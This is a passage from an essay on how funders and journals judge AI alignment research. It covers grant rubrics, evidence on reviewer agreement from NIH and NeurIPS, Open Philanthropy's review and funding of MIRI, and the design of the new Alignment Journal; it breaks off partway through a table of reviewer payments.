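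The critic had spent years running grant competitions for homelessness services in the United States, where federal law required scoring rubrics. A housing programme might earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. The critic thought this system made funders decide what they cared about before they met an applicant they liked, and helped applicants see what to aim for. Funders could still overrule the scores if they wrote down why.

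This criticism was mainly about grants for AI governance, especially political advocacy. The critic argued that most grantmakers come from research and so are more comfortable funding researchers than campaigners. If so, informal judgement may have helped researchers as a group, although it could still hurt those whose work the grantmakers do not know.

The complaint applies only partly to technical research. The Alignment Project published written criteria in advance, but it didn't assign them weights or points, and it gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund uses numbers, but each manager gives a proposal a single overall score, which shows how much the manager likes it but not why. One grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent per dollar, where preventing 100 micro-dooms cuts the risk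 of catastrophe by 0.01%, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly have to use their best judgement.

People who defend looser judgement reply that a rubric would miss unusual work, because it can only give points for qualities its writers have already thought of, and a strange new project may have others. The managers of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offer an example from their time at the Long-Term Future Fund, when they were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted that this kind of public communication was worthwhile, but the videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of new people. However, the managers chose this example themselves, and one success is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed.

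The reply is a good argument against strict cutoffs, such as the Alignment Project's rule that a proposal must pass every criterion. It is a weaker argument against recording scores, because a funder can give a project a low score for actionability and still fund it. Recorded scores would let funders check years later which ones had predicted how projects turned out.

Applicants can also learn to write for a rubric. The critic thought this would rarely matter if funders designed the rubric well, just as the easiest way to pass a food safety inspection is to clean the kitchen. Theoretical research is harder to inspect, because a team can make its theory of change more persuasive without improving the research, and language models have made this very easy. Papers and citations are harder to fake, but giving points for them would mostly measure the wrong thing. A better rubric for theory might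 give points for a precise question, clearly stated assumptions, and an account of which results would make the team give up.

Funders with too many applications may also be tempted to let AI make the first cut. In a publicly funded British cybersecurity call, AI removed half of the applications before any person saw them, Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the organisers agreed to look again at every application, according to its follow-up article, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). Human reviewers who must get through 800 outlines in a week may be no better than AI at spotting an unusual idea, but one of them might be curious about it.

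### Evidence from grant panels in medicine

The best evidence on how well reviewers judge proposals comes from medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier, Markus Brauer and colleagues copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real cancer research applications. Two scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different ones. The reviewers all had the same instructions but disagreed about how to turn a list of strengths and weaknesses into a number, which suggests that a written form may not make reviewers consistent.

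All 25 applications had eventually won funding, which makes the result less damning than it sounds. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero* that agreement between reviewers can disappear when researchers look only at strong applications. Reviewers agreed fairly well when the whole range was included, so they can usually spot a bad proposal even if they cannot rank the good ones.

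If the same holds for alignment research, the Alignment Project's reviewers probably agreed about the weakest of the 800 outlines. Luck would have mattered more near the cutoff and in the choice of 60 projects from a shortlist of 101. Reviewers of alignment research may well agree less than cancer researchers do, because they also disagree about how hard alignment is and what future AI will look like.

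A funder can reduce the role of luck by asking more people. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, and the funder averages k reviewers, the correlation between that average and the average of another k similar reviewers is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.3, averaging the scores of three reviewers raises reliability from 0.3 to 0.56, and averaging ten raises it to 0.81. If the scores are uncorrelated, adding reviewers does not help. Small funders will struggle to find ten people who understand singular learning theory. Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong.

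In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested panels' judgment by comparing the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 with what the researchers later produced. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' publication records, past grants and institutions, so the panels were not just picking famous people.

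Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 funded grants with scores in the best 20%, because funders now reject most of the rest. Among these grants, the scores did little to predict which projects would do well. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applicants, so its reviewers also had to choose among the top proposals, which NIH panels do badly.

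Citations and patents are also a poor guide to whether alignment research reduces risk. Engineers might cite a paper on learning theory thousands of times because it helps them train better models, even if nobody uses it to make a model safer. A panel that predicted citations perfectly could therefore still choose projects that don't reduce risk.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers treat new ideas. A leading medical school had received 150 proposals for small grants on a hormone-related disease. The team assigned them at random to 142 researchers, who scored 15 each without knowing who had written them. The team measured novelty by checking how often a proposal combined medical keywords that no earlier publication had combined. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were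 also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more flaws.

The experiment compared scores, not later results, so the reviewers may have been right about some of the novel proposals. Many combinations of ideas are new because they don't work. But reviewers of alignment theory have far fewer established methods to compare a strange proposal with than the medical reviewers did. If they share a dislike of novelty, averaging more of their scores will not remove it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method gives a strange proposal a better chance, since one recommender who likes it may be enough to get it funded.

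## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose budget was about $2 million a year. The largest grant it considered was $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Most of MIRI's research was in agent foundations, which few people outside MIRI knew well enough to judge. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found the work hard to assess, so they set up an unusually thorough review. They published their reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published its predictions of what the reviewers would say.

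### Who judged what

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. One was the work on theorem provers that reason about their own proofs. The other four concerned *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove. Two of these were finished papers, one was a rough draft, and one was a new result called logical induction that MIRI had not yet written up. The selection favoured work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would produce.

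Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all outsiders, wrote reviews, as did Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it related to safe AI. He and Christiano also reviewed logical induction after MIRI presented it to them in person. No outsider saw it, because MIRI still wanted to keep it confidential. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then spent a day discussing their findings.

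Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the outsiders and the advisers different questions, as he explained in an email that Soares later published. The outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited time to compute. Beckstead deliberately did not ask them about AI risk. The advisers would judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and then whether more results like these would reduce AI risk.

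This was a sensible division. A professor who specialises in theorem provers can tell whether a result is new, but may never have thought about how advanced AI could go wrong. The advisers had thought about that but did not know every subfield. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser admits being unqualified to judge the technical merit of the theorem-prover paper.

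The drawback was that the verdict on relevance depended on very few people. As MIRI (2016) pointed out, all four advisers had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed research much closer to ordinary machine learning. They may have had good reasons to prefer that approach, but they had chosen it before they judged MIRI's.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

One of the papers, *Inductive Coherence*, illustrates the difficulty the reviewers faced. It deals with claims such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Someone who has not computed the digit would reasonably give this a probability of 10%, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this.

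*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as likely as any statement that implies it, so a perfect reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit. If the claim is false, its probability must be zero by the same argument. The theory therefore can't describe a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation yet. MIRI cared about this because any AI will have to act on conclusions it hasn't had time to check.

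The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes a statement f and a number n and returns a probability M(n, f). As n grows, the algorithm works through more proofs, and its estimates settle towards final values that obey the laws of probability. The researchers also wanted the estimates to behave well before they settled, for instance on an endless series of statements in which each implies the next. They proved that an algorithm can do all this.

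One outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to care about those particular properties. The reviewer also pointed out that the running time is doubly exponential in n. If the algorithm took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, it would need about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and a 309-digit number of steps when n is 10. Anyone who had to stop early would probably be unable to tell how far the estimate was from its final value. The other outside reviewer wanted to see a natural example where this algorithm gives a sensible probability and older methods do not.

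Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, but said that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe methods that no computer could carry out, however long it ran, so an algorithm that could run in principle was already progress. This is a fair reply, but although the reviewers could check the proofs, they could not check whether the paper was a first step towards a theory that someone would eventually use.

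One adviser worried that the guarantees in *Inductive Coherence* are about what happens eventually, so a machine could satisfy them and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would correct it. The adviser thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the paper. They preferred work such as a recent fix for the tendency of Q-learning, a popular method of training AI by trial and error, to make systems too optimistic. Soares answered that machine learning researchers would do that kind of work anyway, so MIRI would make less difference there.

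### The verdict and the $500,000

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the theorem-prover paper, which its outside reviewer called an important milestone. He or she guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, about learning to predict computations whose results arrive later and later, got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert could derive them in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a correct proof.

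Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how much work the results represented altogether. It summarized their answer as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get much more done.

The comparison is harsh, since MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015. But the five results were only a sample of MIRI's work, and the bias towards newer staff probably made MIRI look less productive. The comparison also measures how much the researchers produced, which is weak evidence of whether their work mattered.

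The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transforms the world within 20 years. They were less negative about MIRI's research questions than about its results. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* found too little technical contribution in it, but thought it was worthwhile for somebody to explore that general approach.

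Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and recommended a grant of $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal.

Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with explaining the problem of giving AI the right values before almost anyone else, and thought a small field needed people with unusual views. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

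But Open Philanthropy doubted its own judgement. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood it better. If he was right, a grant could be very valuable, since MIRI was less likely than most researchers to get money from traditional funders.

Even after 12 reviewers and 100 hours of study, Open Philanthropy felt that one could make a case for any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year, a range as wide as the one it had started with. It chose a sum similar to what it expected to pay strong academics, partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it.

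### What Soares had predicted

Before the papers went out for review, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the results. Soares gave probabilities that the outside reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he had not thought about the numbers very hard.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* (then "Uniform Coherence") | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outsider was impressed |
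| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One outsider found gaps in the main proof, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* (the draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (theorem provers) | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outsider was impressed |

Soares's predictions can't be scored exactly, because the reviewers did not use his labels, but they were fairly accurate. He expected the reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to say that the mathematics was correct but the purpose unclear, which is close to what one of them wrote. He also foresaw complaints that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored the standard tools of its field. However, he said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, and one outsider thought that problems in that paper's proof meant its results had not been established. Soares conceded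 that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

He was also too pessimistic about the theorem-prover paper. He had expected most reviewers not to understand it, but Open Philanthropy found someone who knew the field well. One miss at 10% in a set of four forecasts is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. The paper had a working implementation and belonged to a field with settled standards, so an outsider could recognise good work. The advisers who judged its relevance were less enthusiastic. One thought it about as promising as other AI safety research, and another thought it less promising. Open Philanthropy would have learned much less if it had asked everyone for a single overall score.

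Soares expected this split too. For the theorem-prover paper, he gave a 50% chance that the advisers would see good progress on MIRI's own terms, but only a 15% chance that they would think it important for reducing AI risk. His forecasts show that he understood how other experts saw MIRI's work, but not that those experts were wrong, since someone with a bad idea can also predict that experts will dislike it.

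### What would have counted against MIRI?

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. It said this would probably be true whether or not it had made progress. If so, the poor reviews were hardly evidence at all. Bayes' theorem makes the point precisely:

odds after the review = odds before × (chance of such a review if the work is valuable ÷ chance of it if the work is worthless)

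Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder starts with a 10% chance that the work is valuable. If valuable and worthless work are equally likely to get a lukewarm review, such a review leaves the chance at 10%. If valuable work gets a lukewarm review 60% of the time and worthless work 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. If all other reviews are enthusiastic, an enthusiastic one would raise the chance from 10% to about 31%. When the research is this strange, a funder can learn much more from an expert's enthusiastic review than from a lukewarm one.

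Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a reason to expect reviewers to be unimpressed. In comments that Soares published with his own, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mainly meant getting clearer about the problems. His example was "utility indifference", Stuart Armstrong's proposal for an AI that would not care whether anyone switched it off. The proposal failed completely, but it turned a vague worry about off switches into a problem that people could work on. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be so simple at their core that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

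He may well be right about how such ideas look afterwards, but his argument makes MIRI very hard to criticise. If a reviewer found the mathematics easy, he could say that this is how success would look, and if the reviewer found it hard and admirable, he could say that MIRI had not yet found the simple core.

Soares was more willing to say what would trouble him. He would be very surprised if an adviser who felt they understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and who understood *Inductive Coherence*, still thought the paper was irrelevant. None of the published reviews quite describes such a case, because the advisers who doubted the relevance of the logical uncertainty papers were also unsure what MIRI had in mind. This should not reassure MIRI much, because if able readers who care about AI safety cannot say what a result is for, the developers of advanced AI are unlikely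 to use it.

One critic similarly wrote that it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing, and that MIRI's prospects of working with the wider AI community looked grim if it could not convince someone like Dewey. In reply, Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had asked him which specific failure an AI would suffer if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares said he had tried to answer when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding partway through the review, Soares found many misunderstandings in it. Soares also regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, but the outsiders reviewed them separately.

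Some evidence could have counted against MIRI even on Yudkowsky's view. If the papers had clarified the problem, they should have led to better results within a few years, and researchers elsewhere should have begun to state the problem in MIRI's terms. A funder could check for both without deciding whether the original proofs were impressive.

### Logical induction and the renewal

MIRI released a better result, *Logical Induction* (2016), in September, the month it announced the grant. The paper gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and uses an imagined market to judge those probabilities.

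In this market, each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Anyone can buy or sell the share at a price equal to the algorithm's probability for the statement. Computer programs trade against the algorithm every day, searching for patterns that its prices don't reflect. Roughly, the algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

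Suppose the algorithm kept pricing shares in claims that distant digits of π are 7s at 30 cents. About one claim in ten is true, so a program that sold one share in each would take in 30 cents and pay out an average of 10 cents per share. After 1,000 digits it would be about $200 ahead, and it could carry on forever. A logical inductor must therefore eventually lower the price to about 10 cents, even if it never finds a quick way to compute the digits.

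Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists. They list 12 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time, and designed logical inductors to have only two of them: a computer can run the algorithm, and traders cannot exploit it in practice. The other ten follow from these two. For instance, the probabilities eventually become consistent with one another, and the algorithm learns to trust its own future beliefs.

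This is a much better answer to the reviewer who had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. It does less to address the adviser's worry about guarantees that hold only eventually, because prices can satisfy a rule against unlimited profits over unlimited time and still be bad today.

Logical induction grew out of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers were steps in the right direction. This does count in the papers' favour, because the reviewers had thought those lines of research unlikely to be productive. But logical induction was also a mathematical result, and it did not resolve the doubts about whether the theory would apply to real AI.

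In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with a grant of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The $1.25 million a year was not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had refused the year before. The main reason for the grant was one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety who had an outstanding reputation in the field and was respected by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

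On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, which is what matters for a long shot. One excited judge had tipped the decision, much as one excited recommender can under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method.

A funder that keeps asking for reviews will eventually find an enthusiastic reviewer, even if the work is worthless. If each of 12 reviewers independently had a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about worthless work, the chance that at least one would be is 72%. Open Philanthropy partly guarded against this by requiring qualifications that few people have. It also said that it would not generally make such a grant to any lab because of an enthusiastic review alone, and that this review counted because it added to the original case for MIRI. But it did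 not name the reviewer, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight the review deserved.

### Dewey's 10%

Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had published his own assessment earlier in 2017. As he understood it, MIRI argued that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to correct some systems once they become capable enough, so even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. Developers would probably make such mistakes, the argument went, if they lacked a satisfying account of how an AI should reason. Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaints about the existing theories.

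He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would fit the first advanced AI systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a fault in a working AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he knew of no one who had applied it to a real system. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon offered better examples of useful theory.

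Dewey also estimated the chance that MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI when advanced AI first became possible. He put it at about 20% if the research reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He lowered the figure to about 10% after allowing for other research, especially on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He based his decision on the lower figure because it comes closer to counterfactual impact, which is small if another approach works, even if MIRI's theory is good.

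Dewey was keen to fund some of this research even at a 10% chance, because few others would. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the theory would apply and to give other researchers a chance to become advocates. He was ambivalent about paying for it to grow, but Open Philanthropy increased its grant.

Dewey's weakest argument was that if the research were very promising, it would have won more admirers among AI researchers. He gave a counterexample himself. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social distance and poor communication, but he did not think these explained the poor reviews, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and some had praised the theorem-prover work.

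### What became of the agenda

MIRI was already changing direction when the larger grant arrived. It later wrote that its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new set of alignment projects that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale.

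In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. But by 2019 it was setting the grant amount by combining the judgements of a committee. It described the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) puts that year's grant at $2.65 million over two years. In 2020, Open Philanthropy used the committee again and recommended another $7.7 million. MIRI said this was its largest grant to date and expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years. The four grants totalled about $14.6 million, and the smallest was the one that followed the most careful review.

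In 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without government action to slow AI down. MIRI (2024) then announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. It praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. The advisers had warned in 2016 that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI quickly. MIRI's leaders came to share this concern about time, but they did not say that the team had pursued the wrong kind of theory.

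The researchers planned to carry on independently. In August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured new funding. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a comment under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, still thought the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

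MIRI has plenty of money again. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI also received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. These gifts are weak evidence of what donors think of agent foundations, because MIRI (2025) had asked for the money mainly to warn the public about superintelligence and work on an international agreement to stop its development. MIRI now supports only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

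## Journals and conferences as judges

Few funders can commission a dozen reviews of one organisation, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI. Most rely on journals and conferences instead, where a few specialists read each manuscript and an editor or committee decides whether to accept it. A grantmaker who finds a published paper in an application can assume somebody qualified looked for mistakes and thought it was worth publishing.

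Peer review covers only part of what a funder needs to know. It can help a funder judge success, although reviewers rarely rerun an experiment and may skim a long proof. Reviewers seldom consider transfer or adoption. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a theorem about corrigible agents follows from its assumptions without asking whether any company could build such an agent.

### Four places to send a theorem

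Suppose two researchers have proved a theorem about when an AI agent will let people switch it off, but have no experiment or benchmark score. The founders of the Alignment Journal, which launched in 2026 to publish this kind of research, argue that every existing type of venue would serve these researchers badly.

A machine learning conference would give an answer fairly quickly. But conferences often recruit reviewers from the people who submitted papers that year, and give them little time or reason to be careful. The founders also think that conferences overvalue short-term gains in performance and often have no room for work outside conventional computer science.

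A traditional journal in mathematics or philosophy would not expect a benchmark score. But its reviewers might not know the alignment literature or see why anyone would study off switches, and they could take a very long time to reply. A workshop might attract people who understand the problem, but workshops are not very selective about quality, and workshop papers do little for an academic career.

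The authors could also post the theorem online the same day. According to a page on the EA Forum, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum chose in 2018 to build a website rather than a journal because they expected faster and more thorough peer review. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes how alignment researchers exchange ideas through many media besides papers. A popular post can get excellent criticism within hours, but an unpopular one may get none. When a post has no criticism, a grantmaker can't easily tell whether readers found no problems or never read it.

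Academics and alignment researchers also distrust each other. The Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), a forerunner of the new journal, listed complaints from both sides. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent old ideas. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too concerned with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The editors found substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

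The journal's founders have an interest in finding fault with other venues, and they offer no measurements. But there is good evidence on how reliable the decisions of machine learning conferences are.

### When two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. They mostly agreed about what to reject, but each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

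NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. The first committee accepted half of these, or 11.5% of all papers, and the second rejected them. Since each committee accepted roughly 23% of papers, the second rejected about half of the first one's choices. It would have rejected 77% of them if the committees had chosen at random, so the reviewers did much better than chance. The paper also concludes that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

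In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with better scores got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones, much like the NIH grant panels.

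A single rejection therefore tells a funder little about a paper's quality. Acceptance is better evidence, but authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Suppose a borderline paper has a 40% chance of acceptance at any one conference. It then has a 78% chance of getting into at least one of three. Neither experiment looked at alignment theory separately. Reviewers probably agree even less about a theorem on off switches than about a new training method, because they have no shared benchmark and may disagree about whether the problem exists.

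### A journal for alignment theory

The new journal's organisers learned some of what not to do from the first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD, which grew out of a 2024 conference on mathematical alignment research. The issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned each author two other submissions at random, so they often reviewed work outside their expertise.

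The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who choose its papers or appoint others to lead the reviews. They have three main criteria. The first is correctness, which means that the claims deserve belief and the authors state serious caveats prominently. The second is insight into how intelligent systems work, and a better benchmark score alone does not count. The third is value, which means that the paper should be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now.

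None of these criteria requires reviewers to forecast whether the paper will reduce the risk from AI. This makes the journal unusually open to research with an indirect payoff. Reviewers can also answer the question they are asked, since they know what they and their colleagues would want to read. The funder still has to judge whether the results will transfer and be adopted.

The editors also want each paper to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, one of the first submissions, is a good example. An earlier theorem showed that any agent that performs almost optimally on a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its surroundings, and that someone could partly reconstruct this model by querying the agent. That theorem assumed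 that the agent never acts at random and can see everything in its environment, and the new paper drops both assumptions. Its result doesn't depend on any particular AI system, so it will still hold after current models are obsolete.

The work on the Gemini probes would do worse. Its error rates would mean little without Gemini and the test data, although the finding that averaging dilutes a short harmful passage might still hold. A paper on the small network that learned modular addition would also have trouble getting accepted, because the editors reject interpretability papers that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The paper would need a more general claim, for instance about when researchers can be sure they have found the method a network uses.

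The test works well for excluding results that will soon be out of date, but it easily lets through irrelevant ones, such as a theorem about agents that nobody will ever build. The editors partly address this by asking that conceptual arguments be "precise enough to be wrong", but developers may still learn nothing from a precise claim about an imaginary agent.

The journal's editors also want more negative results, such as impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can explain the failure. Stuart Armstrong's failed proposal for an AI that would not care about its off switch might have qualified. Such papers are very useful to funders, who otherwise tend to hear about an agenda's successes and have to guess at its dead ends. They also give researchers some academic credit for abandoning an approach that doesn't work.

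The editors turn away a lot of other work without sending it to reviewers, including benchmarks and datasets, tests of models' capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical advance, training methods judged mainly by performance, and surveys that only summarise. Machine learning conferences already publish much of this work. The journal does invite rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading AI systems.

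MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that anyone could now submit a paper to the journal. That day it listed four papers under review and had not published any. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One paper surveys more than 20 ways of controlling superintelligent AI and concentrates on their limitations, and the editors evidently thought this was enough synthesis to send it out for review. Funders can judge only the journal's design until it has published and rejected a fair number of papers.

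### What reviewers write and what they earn

Readers of a published paper normally learn that the reviewers approved it, but not what reservations they had. The Alignment Journal therefore plans to print a *reviewer abstract*, which it now calls a review summary, beside the authors' own abstract. One of the reviewers writes it to help readers decide whether to read the paper, and describes the paper's weaknesses and how it relates to earlier work.

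The organisers tried this at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. One of the papers, "Communication & Trust" by Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, concerns updateless decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski asks when an agent that follows this theory would have no reason to rewrite itself to follow another. In his own abstract, he explains which earlier work he builds on and says that communication between an agent's different moments can relieve the pressure to self-modify.

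An outsider can learn much more from the reviewer, Daniel Herrmann. He thinks the paper's more important contribution may be its definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. If researchers agreed on such a definition, they might finally be able to compare decision theories without assuming from the start which is right. But Herrmann warns that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He describes the contribution as "conceptual clarification through formalization rather than surprising theorems". He also says the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for choosing between them.

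A grantmaker who knows no decision theory could learn from this review what Demski achieved and what to ask him next. It would not help much in comparing his paper with another, because the organisers told reviewers to describe specific weaknesses and avoid an overall verdict. Other ODYSSEY reviewers were just as frank. One called a paper's main result a fairly straightforward extension of known work, though still useful. Another could not tell what a model of general intelligence implied in practice, or how much anyone should believe it.

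Funders will see reviewer abstracts only for accepted papers. Authors can also withdraw a paper if they and the reviewer cannot agree on the wording, so an editor who wants to keep the paper has a reason to soften the criticism. The organisers worried about such conflicts at ODYSSEY but found very few.

The organisers also offered the ODYSSEY reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, plus the abstract, reviewing cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference. The pilot is weak evidence that payment works, because when the organisers described it, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the payments.

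The journal expects to pay more. Its proposed starting point was $100 per review plus $20 per page, doubled if the review is excellent. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
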